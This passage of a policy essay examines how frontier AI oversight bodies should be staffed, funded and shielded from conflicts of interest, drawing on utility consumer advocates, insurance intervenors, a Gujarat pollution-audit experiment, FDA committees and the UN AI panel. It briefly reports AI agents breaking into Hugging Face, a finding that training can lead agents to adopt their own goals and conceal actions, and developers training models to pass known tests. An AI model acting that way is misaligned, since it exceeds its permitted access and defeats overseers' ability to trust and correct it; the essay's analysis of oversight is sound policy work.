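For frontier AI, the EU's division looks the most useful of the three, provided the two bodies talk to each other. For example, a consumer group that suspects a model is harming teenagers needs a way to submit its evidence to the scientists and get a written answer.

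### Leaders chosen for rank

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security created an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airports. Of its 22 founding members, 13 ran companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia, Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum. Four led civil society organisations, three held public office and two were researchers.

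Critics objected that the people selling AI systems would be advising on how to limit them, and that open-source developers had little voice. The secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, did, however, deliberately exclude social media companies. A chief executive can also commit a company to something on the spot, which a policy officer can't.

But chief executives have little time to check a technical paper, and they usually know less about a particular test than the engineer who designed it. In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, that divided voluntary responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. On 20 January 2025, the day the administration changed, the department ended all memberships on its advisory committees. The board had lasted about nine months. Its famous members didn't protect the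 board, because it rested on an executive order and the new president had no reason to keep it.

### The American balance rule

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires the membership of federal advisory committees to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions. It also requires most meetings and papers to be open to the public.

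Courts have found the balance rule hard to enforce. In 1989 a federal appeals court rejected a consumer group's challenge to a committee on food safety, and one judge thought balance was too vague for courts to assess. Courts can still enforce the rule in extreme cases. In 2020 a federal judge found that a presidential commission on policing had broken it by drawing all its members from law enforcement, but the ruling came only weeks before the commission was due to finish its report.

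Officials can also avoid the law by asking people for advice individually, letting a contractor assemble the panel, or leaving the real work to a subcommittee whose parent committee formally adopts the result. Congress has exempted some bodies and allowed the homeland security secretary to exempt others. The executive order that called for the department's AI board required the secretary to set it up under that provision.

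The act covers only groups that the government establishes or controls. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 gives federal approval to regular meetings among the companies on safety standards, according to Austin. If the companies run those meetings themselves, the balance rule probably doesn't apply, even though officials may adopt what the companies agree on.

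A law founding an AI body could improve on a requirement for "balance" by specifying the views the body needs. It might reserve at least two seats for people who can read a test report and have no commercial interest in AI, and one for someone from an organisation whose members have been harmed by AI systems, so that a court could tell whether the seats were filled.

### Who may speak for civil society

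The label "civil society" covers very different organisations. The civil society reviewers of the International AI Safety Report include NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. The list also has research institutes and think tanks, but no trade union or national consumer organisation. These reviewers may have given excellent advice, but someone counting civil society names would overestimate how many groups spoke for the people who use AI or lose work to it.

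"Users" is a similarly loose category. Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016) found that organisations of large industrial and commercial customers dominated consumer representation before Ontario's energy regulator. Factories and households both want cheap electricity, but each would like the other to pay more of the fixed costs. In AI, "users" includes both a bank that buys a model to screen loan applications and the applicants it rejects.

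*Canada’s National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, an October 2026 open letter from AI by All, asks the Canadian prime minister for meaningful and permanent representation of civil society, Indigenous Peoples and other communities on a new national council. Permanent seats would stop a government from dropping its critics, but the council would still need a way to decide who fills those seats.

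| Method | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Self-nomination: groups apply and officials check them against published criteria | Finds groups officials have never heard of | Favours groups with staff to spare |
| Election by peers: registered groups vote for representatives | Representatives answer to the groups they speak for | Companies can register friendly groups to vote |
| Appointment: a minister or official chooses | Can fill a gap in expertise | Officials may choose agreeable critics |
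| Lot: a random draw of citizens, adjusted for age, region and so on | Very hard for anyone to pack | Members depend on whoever briefs them |

Election by peers works best where the groups already know one another. The Global Fund, which pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has voting board seats for non-governmental organisations and for people affected by the diseases, and these constituencies choose their own representatives. Choosing members by lot also has supporters in AI, and Frazier (2026) interviews Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, about it in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*. A randomly chosen group of citizens could reasonably advise on how much risk the public will accept in return for faster medical research, but it could not tell whether a company had properly tested its AI model for biological weapons risks.

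A small AI body could combine the methods by letting registered groups elect most of the civil society members and having the government appoint one or two more with technical skills the elected members lack. Regular elections would also keep the seats open to challenge, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

Any of these methods can admit a front group, which presents itself as a public movement while working for a company. In the 1990s, the tobacco company Philip Morris funded the National Smokers Alliance, which a public relations firm organised to oppose smoking bans. California makes this deception harder by requiring groups that want payment for challenging insurance prices to first submit their corporate records, their funding sources and an account of their consumer protection work.

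Officials choosing members for an AI body could ask for the same papers, along with answers to a few questions:

- Who founded the group, and who can dismiss its director?
- Does it have members, and can they vote on its positions?
- Has it ever publicly opposed its largest funder?
- Did it exist before the law it wants to influence?

No single answer is decisive. A new safety organisation may have one donor and no members, and a group can sincerely agree with a company on open-source AI. But a group that a company founded, pays for and could close should take one of the company's seats.

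### What consumer advocates achieved in electricity

Since the early 1970s, 33 American states have created consumer advocates, publicly funded offices that represent customers when a state commission sets electricity prices. These offices provide the best evidence of what happens when a government pays for an expert opponent of the companies it regulates.

*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) examines all 1,349 major price reviews of US electric utilities from 1980 to 2007. In a review, the commission decides what return the utility's shareholders may earn and how households and businesses will share the costs. Utilities usually choose when to ask for a review, and if they wait until they expect a good result, advocates will look weaker than they are. To correct for this, the study also estimates how likely each review was to happen.

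| Outcome | Difference where a state had an advocate |
|---|---|
| Chance of a review in a given year | 14 percentage points lower (the average was about 28 per cent) |
| Return the commission allowed | 0.45 percentage points lower |
| Average household bill, from the lower return | About $6 a year lower |
| Average household bill, from a smaller share of costs | About $42 a year lower |

For an average utility with $1.75 billion of shareholders' equity, 0.45 percentage points comes to $7.9 million a year. A typical advocate's office had 10 to 15 staff and an annual budget of $1 million to $2 million, so customers got back much more than the office cost.

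The household share is the least certain figure, because only three states created an advocate in the years covered by the data on it. The estimate for returns has a broader basis, but it still depends on the roughly half of advocates that states created after 1980. A wave of public anger about prices might have produced both a new advocate and a tougher commission. To check, the researchers used the existence of a state ombudsman, who handles complaints about government but takes no part in price reviews, to predict which states would have an advocate. This gave a larger effect, 0.83 percentage points. But voters who want an ombudsman may also want tougher commissioners, so the check doesn't fully rule out public anger as the explanation.

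The study also measures only which way decisions moved, not whether they improved. Most of the household saving came from charging businesses more. A lower return for utilities is an improvement only if the earlier return was too high. If the return falls too low, utilities may stop building what customers will need.

A 2006 case in Illinois shows how an advocate can change a decision. The utility Commonwealth Edison asked for a return of 11 per cent. The Citizens Utility Board, the state's consumer advocate, hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for a much lower return. The state's utility commission did not adopt the board's figure but commented on the value of its approach. It allowed 10.045 per cent, below even the 10.19 per cent its own staff had recommended.

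Fremeth and colleagues trace this influence to specific rights. Advocates receive everything the utility files, can intervene in the hearing with their own witnesses, and can appeal to a court. The commission must base its decision on the evidence and explain why it preferred one position to another, or a court may overturn the decision. The researchers warn that the results may not carry over to other countries. Britain created similar consumer bodies with substantial resources, but its regulators had much weaker duties to respond to them.

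Independence is another condition, though an advocate can have too much of it. Stein (2012) compares state and federal advocates in *Perilous Proxies* and concludes that independence from politics helped the state offices but seems to have hindered the federal ones. Congress created several of those federal offices in the 1970s, and they did not last. Stein thinks a national advocate can lose touch with the people it represents and needs a way to answer to them directly. A national AI advocate might therefore report to a council elected by consumer groups and unions.

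### What insurance adds

*Preventing Capture Through Consumer Empowerment Programs* (Schwarcz, 2014) compares two ways of giving consumers more influence in insurance regulation. In proxy advocacy, an independent government office speaks for the public. Tripartite programmes instead support outside groups, for example with seats on an advisory panel or payment for taking part in hearings. Schwarcz, a law professor, had first-hand experience of the subject, as Consumer Federation of America (2009) lists him among the funded consumer representatives at the regulators' association.

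He found considerable promise in several of these programmes. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* summarises his conditions for success: consumer representatives need a shared purpose and focus, and their organisations need legitimacy and expertise. *The Possibility of Preventing Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) reports that he also thought combining the two most successful forms could work better than either alone.

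Texas has a government advocate, the Office of Public Insurance Counsel (OPIC). OPIC reported that in the 2025 fiscal year it reviewed over 1,200 company filings and saved consumers more than $13 million, over $10 for each dollar it spent on this work. The office calculated these savings itself, and they include price increases that it only postponed. In 2008 a state review considered merging the office into the state's insurance regulator, but it remained a separate agency. Claims Journal (2008) reported that several insurers' associations supported the merger, while the state's insurance commissioner wanted the office to stay independent. Since the associations wanted the office merged into the regulator, it was probably costing insurers money.

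In California, outside groups can challenge an insurer's prices under Proposition 103, a law that voters passed in 1988. A group that makes a substantial contribution can recover its costs from the company. ICLE's *The Questionable Value of California’s Rate Intervenors*, a critical brief from a law and economics think tank, quotes Schwarcz as saying that a range of organisations took part until about 2004, after which one group, Consumer Watchdog, became almost the only regular participant. Consumer Watchdog, whose founder wrote Proposition 103, received 87 per cent of the $12.2 million that the state awarded from 2013 to 2023.

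One dominant group has the shared purpose that Schwarcz recommends, but no competitors to correct its mistakes. Schwarcz noted that judges in the hearings often doubted the group's positions, and one called its statistical work "without merit". The Los Angeles Times' *He claims to have saved California homeowners billions* (2024) recounts that the office of Ricardo Lara, the state's insurance commissioner, accused the group of "defending its own piggy bank".

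In 2025 California Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara proposed new rules on paying groups in the state's consumer intervenor program. Consumer Watchdog (2025) objected that the rules would let the commissioner reduce or refuse a group's pay when he had not expressly adopted its position. Lara replied in *Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara Response to letter opposing transparency and accountability reforms* that the money belongs to consumers and that the system had lacked basic accountability. By May 2026 several groups were asking his successor to reverse the change (Americans for Financial Reform, *The Next California Insurance Commissioner Must Fully Restore The Consumer Intervenor Program*, 2026).

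Groups shouldn't be paid for repeating what officials already know. But if officials can withhold a critic's pay for disagreeing, they will get less criticism. An AI body could ask someone outside the agency, such as an auditor or a retired judge, to decide which contributions were useful, regardless of whether officials accepted them.

### How far utility pricing resembles AI safety

In both fields, a few companies hold most of the facts and meet the regulator repeatedly, while the people affected are numerous and scattered.

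AI oversight differs greatly from utility regulation, though. Any state can hire an expert to estimate a utility's allowed return, a single number, using established methods from finance, but AI testers still disagree about what a test proves. Consumers mostly agree that they want lower bills, whereas the public may want both faster access to a new medical model and stricter checks on it, so an AI advocate would have no obvious position to take. An AI advocate's office would also cost more, because it would have to compete with AI companies for scarce testers.

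Timing matters even more. Utilities in the study had a review every 3.6 years on average, and a commission could correct a price at the next one. A frontier model may be obsolete within a year, and no one can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. An advocate who brings good evidence six months late still helps electricity customers, but may do nothing for AI safety.

Utilities asked for fewer reviews in states with advocates, but they eventually have to go through one if they want to raise prices. A company on a voluntary AI body, by contrast, can leave as soon as a well-informed critic joins. The electricity results therefore support giving civil society staff, evidence and a right to a reasoned answer in a compulsory process. They are much weaker evidence of what an extra seat on a voluntary board would achieve.

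### Wider membership and slower decisions

In October 2026, Austin argued that AI governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable, citing a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. The usual reply is that wider membership slows decisions because each new member brings evidence that someone has to read, and minor objections can take time away from serious ones.

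ICLE makes this case about California, where insurers waited an average of 236 days over five years for a decision on home insurance prices. But the average wait was 157 days from 2013 to 2019 and 293 days from 2020 to 2022, and outside groups had the right to intervene throughout, so something else must explain at least part of the increase. According to ICLE's brief, the insurance department couldn't finish its own reviews within the legal time limit.

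Participation also takes up groups' time. Katz and Schneider (2023) found that utility consumer advocates now have to cover working groups, task forces and legislative hearings as well as price cases. A government that invites the same five safety organisations to eight AI bodies will overstretch them. One body with four well-staffed civil society members would probably move faster than a 280-member consortium and challenge companies more.

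Some decisions can't wait even for a small body. If testers find that a model can break into hospital networks, officials should be able to delay its release immediately and explain the decision to the members afterwards. Most questions about standards are less urgent, and for those a fixed deadline of, say, 60 days would give every member time to comment and prevent any of them, including companies, from blocking a decision by stalling.

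## Paying for the body and controlling conflicts of interest

A collaborative body needs money for staff, computing power and members' time, and much of the money available for AI safety comes from people with a stake in AI companies. A conflict of interest is a financial or professional tie that could sway a member's judgement, even if no one takes a bribe.

Suppose a testing organisation earns $3 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If an honest bad report makes it 40 percentage points more likely to lose the contract, the report costs it about $6 million in expected revenue. This can influence the testers even if nobody at the developer mentions it, and they may not notice. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Bazerman and others suggesting that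 auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

### Four ways to pay

**Payment by the company examined.** Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Since the 1970s, the bank or company selling the debt has usually paid for the rating. Before 2008, a bank selling securities made from bundled mortgages could go to another agency if it disliked the first one's rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006.

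Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that payment mattered, although falling house prices would have made some honest raters wrong too. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that borrowers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

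Reforms mostly left this arrangement in place. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to charge upfront, so their fees no longer depended on the bank liking the result, but the bank still chose the agency. Nguyen and colleagues consider the rating agencies the closest analogy to AI companies paying their own evaluators.

**A compulsory levy.** The law could make every frontier developer pay into a pool, perhaps in proportion to the computing power it uses for training, and have a public office spend the money. A developer then can't withhold payment after a bad result. (FINRA's members pay compulsory fees too, but FINRA spends them itself.)

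The industry as a whole can still bargain over a levy. US drug companies have paid fees towards the government's drug reviews since 1992, and every few years the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) negotiates with them over what it will do in return, including how fast it will work. An AI law could prevent such bargaining by fixing the formula for the levy and keeping the content and speed of tests out of the negotiations. The body would also need a reserve, because very few frontier AI companies would pay the levy. If one of four equal payers failed, the body would lose a quarter of its income.

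**Public budgets.** Tax money makes the body independent of companies but dependent on politicians, who can cut its budget after an unwelcome report or give it too little from the start. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a 40-member scientific panel to assess the risks and benefits of AI, but asked the secretary-general to support it "within existing resources". This left the panel with no budget of its own, so it has to look for donors. The document encouraged governments, companies and foundations to donate.

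**Philanthropy.** Foundations can pay quickly and have no product to sell, but those that fund AI work often get their wealth from technology. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood is a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Further donations, possibly $40 billion a year, depended on two AI companies listing their shares.

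Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity (Fortune, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, October 2026). A safety group hoping for some of that money would gain from a high Anthropic share price, even if the donors attached no conditions.

A levy that a public office spends looks like the best of the four funding options for testing particular models. The companies that create the need for testing pay for it, and none of them can reward a lenient tester.

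### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to pay an examiner comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme has required highly polluting plants to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution. The rules looked strict because an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify firms that filed false reports.

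But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system. Their sample was the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat. By random draw, 233 of them got the new system for 2009 and 2010, and 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

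1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to do the work and leave a small profit.
3. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

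The colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulate air pollution, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

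Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely, which implies a false-reporting rate of around 5 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement can't be due to the new system attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, than plants under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11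 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The plants got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, but this evidence is weaker because it compares two periods instead of randomly assigned groups. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, because re-checks do little if a plant can still hire the most lenient auditor, and assigning auditors at random doesn't help much when the fee is too low to pay for measurements.

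### Rules for AI evaluators

| In Gujarat | Equivalent rule for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | A public office draws the evaluator by lot from those qualified to run the test; the developer can object only by showing a specific conflict |
| Flat fee from a pool | A levy covers staff and computing power, and the fee is the same whatever the result |
| Unannounced re-checks | A second team repeats some of the tests on a saved copy of the same model |
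| Pay for accuracy | Evaluators earn a bonus for each serious problem that the second team confirms |

The last rule differs from Gujarat's because AI tests are less settled. Each pollutant had a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, whereas two good teams can test the same AI model for cyberattack skills and get different results because one wrote better instructions for the model. If evaluators' pay depended on matching a second team's results, they would stick to standard tests and avoid the unusual attempts that uncover new dangers. A bonus for confirmed problems might lead evaluators to exaggerate small ones, so the body would have to define "serious" in advance.

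Frontier AI also has far fewer companies and evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and each took many readings, so a dishonest firm would probably face a re-check. An AI evaluator that examined two models a year, each with a 20 per cent chance of a re-check, would face no re-checks in 64 per cent of years (0.8 × 0.8). The body should therefore re-check part of the work on every model. Random assignment is also a weaker safeguard, because with only three qualified evaluators, each would soon be assigned to the same developer again.

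Plant operators in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their plants more cleanly that day. An AI developer that knows what is in a test can similarly train its model to pass, so some tests need to stay secret.

Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat partly because the regulator acted on violations. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants. A voluntary AI body could copy the payment system and still change little if nobody had the power to act on its reports.

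### Separate money for separate jobs

Gujarat's auditors measured pollution against limits that others had already set. In AI, whoever pays for writing the limits could influence every later test. In their July 2026 proposal for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend different funding for each of the three jobs they want to separate.

| Job | Who would pay or do it |
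|---|---|
| Safety specifications: what "safe" and "tested" mean | Only neutral money from outside the industry |
| Testing infrastructure: shared tools that make results comparable | Companies, through an engineering group such as MLCommons |
| Evaluation: testing the models | Public interest institutions, for example RAND working with the Center for Democracy & Technology |

They also want companies to commit money and model access together, for several years, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either. The access would include models a company uses only internally.

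The strictest rule is right to apply to writing specifications, because a lenient definition of "safe" weakens every test, while a biased evaluator distorts only the results for the models it examines. Writing specifications also costs much less than testing frontier models, so a public budget could pay for it. The rule would exclude a foundation whose money comes from Anthropic shares, which seems right for this job even though such a foundation is one of the larger possible donors.

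The proposal is less clear about who would pay for evaluation. Direct long-term funding from the companies would bring back part of the rating agencies' problem, and a compulsory pool would be safer. The choice of infrastructure also affects what evaluators measure. If companies pay only for tools that measure cyberattack skills, evaluators will find it easier to measure those than a model's effect on teenagers, for example. An independent group should decide which tools to build, even if companies pay for them.

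Public interest groups can also have conflicts of interest. Technology companies have long been among the donors to the Center for Democracy & Technology, for example, so it would have to follow the same rules as any other evaluator.

### Which ties predict a member's vote

The FDA asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve new drugs. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared the votes of 1,379 committee members with their reported financial interests. Consulting made up 34 per cent of the reported conflicts, ownership 25 per cent and paid speaking 19 per cent, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund (2016).

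| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the company whose drug was under review, relative to a member with no ties |
|---|---|
| Only to that company | 1.49 times |
| To that company and its competitors | No reliable difference |
| On an advisory board for that company only | 4.97 times |

If a member without ties had a 50 per cent chance of voting for the company, a member with ties to that company alone would have about a 60 per cent chance, and a member of the company's advisory board would have about an 83 per cent chance.

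These figures don't prove that money changed anyone's mind, because companies may choose advisers who already like their products. But a body choosing members needs to know whose votes are predictable, whatever the cause. The members had reported these ties to the agency, and the votes still differed, so disclosure evidently did not remove the bias.

Other research on the same committees gives less reason to worry about members' ties. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes a paper that found ties had little practical effect on the outcome of votes. This and the more worrying findings could both be true, since one biased member rarely decides the result of a large committee. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found only a weak link between ties and votes for approval using the FDA's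 narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, members with ties were less likely to vote for approval.

Cooper and Golec also studied what happened after Congress passed a law that effectively excluded committee members with conflicts. Members' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval went up, so the law failed if it was meant to make committees harder on drug companies.

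Together, these studies support removing people from decisions about a company that pays them, but not banning everyone with an industry tie. For a frontier AI body, that might mean the following:

| Member's tie | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Works for, owns shares in or advises the company under examination | May present evidence and answer questions, but leaves before the discussion and vote |
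| Works for or advises a competitor | Declares it; may take part in technical discussion, but doesn't decide the competitor's case |
| Had a small grant or contract from the company that has ended | Declares the amount and dates |
| Belongs to an organisation that depends on the company, or on a donor with a large stake in it | Follows the first rule if the money is a large share of the organisation's budget |

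The second rule is stricter than Pham-Kanter's results alone would justify, because AI developers compete more directly than most academic doctors do, and a developer could gain a great deal by delaying a rival's model.

The results also apply less well to general rules. A drug committee votes on one company's product, so a tie to a competitor may incline a member to vote against it. If a law made every developer pay for testing, each of an expert's consulting ties to developers might be a reason to oppose it. For votes on such rules, the body should count ties to any frontier developer as ties to the industry.

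### The dispute over the UN scientific panel

No more than two members of the UN panel may share a nationality or affiliation. Candidates must declare every financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their declarations up to date. But the UN General Assembly did not require the panel to publish the declarations, and did not say when a member must step aside.

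Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that four of the panel's 40 members had their main jobs at large US technology companies. The panel's elected leaders also have to write its rules of procedure themselves, whereas member governments set the conflict-of-interest rules for the UN's climate and biodiversity panels.

In July 2026, the panel published a preliminary report that named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the panel had not disclosed the amounts or conditions of this funding or included declarations of members' interests, but said this was not evidence of capture. For comparison, the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel keeps them confidential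 but has a standing committee review them.

Tucker and colleagues disclosed that one of them, Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body whose report recommended creating the panel. Their publisher, Tech Policy Press, disclosed that it had received money from the Omidyar Network. These ties don't make their argument wrong, but knowing about them helps readers judge it.

On 21 September, the panel released an assessment of the Hugging Face break-in. Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". The UN's *FAQ* says that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help keep the panel's advice impartial, and that the UN does not review or approve its findings. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) says that officials assessed candidates'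 declarations before nominating them and agreed on precautions where necessary, including recusal (stepping aside from a decision).

The assessment doesn't seem to favour OpenAI, since an investor in the company would be unlikely to welcome its conclusions. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the assessment's finding that basic cybersecurity had been overlooked, and its more serious concern that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions.

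Donors might also influence the panel by supporting researchers who already worry most about losing control of AI. Tucker and colleagues had objected that the July report gave much more attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, which matched the research interests of some prominent members. Those members may be right about which danger is greater. To let outsiders judge, the panel would need to publish each member's declaration, the size of each donation, any recusals and its reasons for choosing topics.

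The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended a stricter rule, that the panel's core committee include nobody with direct ties to industry or government. The European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) bars experts from working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, while they serve. Either rule would probably have kept company employees out. But a ban on employment and contracts wouldn't apply to a researcher whose laboratory depends on funding from a foundation with shares in a developer, so even a strict body needs its members to declare indirect funding.

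### Advisers whose own projects get funding

An expert may also advise a programme that funds the expert's own work. Kahl examines the case of Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. He sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a £27 million research programme run by the UK's AI Security Institute. One of the programme's 60 projects is Bengio's, at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded.

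In October 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked the government what part the advisers played in funding decisions, what interests they had declared, whether any had recused themselves and how much LawZero had received. The government answered that LawZero had a grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months, and that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". It did not answer the questions about declarations and recusals. Kahl stresses that this doesn't mean there were no declarations or recusals, and that the questions are for the institution and are not allegations against Bengio.

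Keeping advisers out of grant selection removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an adviser could still help set a programme's priorities and then apply for its funding. In this case, the first call for applications came out on the day the government announced the board, so board members could have shaped that call only if officials had consulted them earlier. The government hasn't said whether officials did this.

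The Lords also asked about a £720,000 contract that the government had planned to award without competition to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, for work on the safety report. Officials had assessed the conflicts of interest, as the law requires. When asked to publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law requires the government only to confirm that the assessment exists.

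There were good reasons to use people who already worked with the report's chair, and publishing a short summary of those reasons would have let others check them. For grant programmes, it is reasonable to require advisers to declare any plan to apply and to take no part in writing the criteria for that round. Barring them from applying would force the leading researchers in a small field to choose between advising the government and doing the research it needs.

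### Civil society's donors

When civil society representatives have financial ties to companies, the money often goes to their organisation instead of to them personally. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 FDA committee meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38 per cent of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies that year. At 11 per cent, the group's donors included the company whose drug the committee was reviewing.

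The representative's link to the group was often not disclosed at the meeting. About 2 per cent of the FDA's disclosure form covers ties of this kind, under the heading "Other Involvements". The study's figures on drug company funding are probably too low, because the researchers assumed that a group had no drug company donors if they couldn't find any. The study did not test whether the ties changed votes.

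Drug companies have also funded people who speak at public hearings. According to *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy* in the Yale Journal on Regulation, many of the people who spoke for approval of a Sprout Pharmaceuticals drug at an FDA committee's public hearing had received money from Sprout, for example for travel, or represented groups in a coalition called Even the Score. Some patients may have needed travel money to speak, but a neutral fund could have provided it.

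AI groups have similar ties. Anthropic donated $20 million to Public First Action. Coefficient Giving, under its former name Open Philanthropy, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic in 2021. Groups that Coefficient funds still often criticise both companies, but its funding may affect which groups grow large enough to win a seat.

When a collaborative body asks civil society organisations who funds them, it could also ask how much each main donor gives and what stakes that donor holds in AI companies. If more than, say, a fifth of a group's budget came from one developer or one of its major investors, the group's representative would not take part in decisions about that developer. Excluding all such groups from the body would leave mostly volunteers. Public money for participation, like the budgets of state consumer advocates, would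 give these groups an alternative to industry funding.

### Moving between companies and government

Evaluators who hope to work for a developer have a reason to please it. Nguyen and colleagues want evaluation to become a profession rather than a "waystation" to a job at a frontier company. They suggest stable careers, conflict-of-interest rules and scholarships that require a period of public service. US intelligence agencies use such scholarships to compete with private salaries.

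Bans on later employment can make it harder to hire evaluators. If an evaluator earns $250,000 and could earn $800,000 at a developer, a two-year ban on working for any developer would cost them up to $1.1 million, and many good engineers would refuse the job. A narrower ban could cover only companies whose models the evaluator had examined in the past year. Even that might cover every frontier developer, so the body may need to shorten the ban and pay people while it lasts. Six months at full salary would cost the body $125,000 per person.

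People arriving from companies need different rules. They could stay out of decisions about their former employer for a year and sell their shares before they start. US law lets full-time federal employees postpone the tax on shares they have to sell to avoid a conflict, but a private standards body couldn't offer its staff that benefit without a change in the law. The benefit matters to an engineer whose savings are mostly in one AI company's shares.

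Excluding such people altogether, as happened to CAISI's first choice of director, is a serious loss when so few people can test frontier models. Crawford and Sobel's model also suggests that expert advice is worth having despite a small, known bias. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) similarly argues that ties to industry may go together with expertise on the FDA's committees.

The FDA has handled conflicts of interest with waivers. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes two grounds for granting one: the interest is too small to be likely to affect the member's work, or the need for the member outweighs the conflict. An AI body could use the same tests if it published each waiver with the reason and an end date. Repeated waivers for the same kind of expert would show the government which skills it needed to train people in.

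## Giving government and civil society access to the evidence

Rules on money and conflicts of interest can make members independent, but members can judge only the evidence they see. Suppose a new model fails two of a company's ten safety tests. If the company shares only the eight passes, even a careful reviewer with no ties to the industry will conclude that the model is safe. Tripartism deals with this by giving a public interest group all the evidence the regulator has, but in AI the regulator often has little to share.

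### What officials need and who holds it

| Evidence | What it can show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Whether outsiders get the same results as the company | The developer, and any testers and early customers it lets in |
| Safety test results, including failed and abandoned tests | Which dangers the company found and which it never looked for | The developer and its hired evaluators; sometimes a government institute |
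| Incident reports | Whether precautions work in practice | The developer, cloud providers and the victims |
| Internal forecasts | How soon officials will need new rules | The developer's leaders; investors may see parts |

Testers also need a version of the model without safeguards. The public version may refuse to help with a cyberattack, and a tester can't easily tell whether the model lacks the skill or its safeguards are blocking it. Criminals may find a way around those safeguards, so testers need to know what the model can do without them. They also need access to models that a company uses only internally, which a testing scheme tied to release dates would miss.

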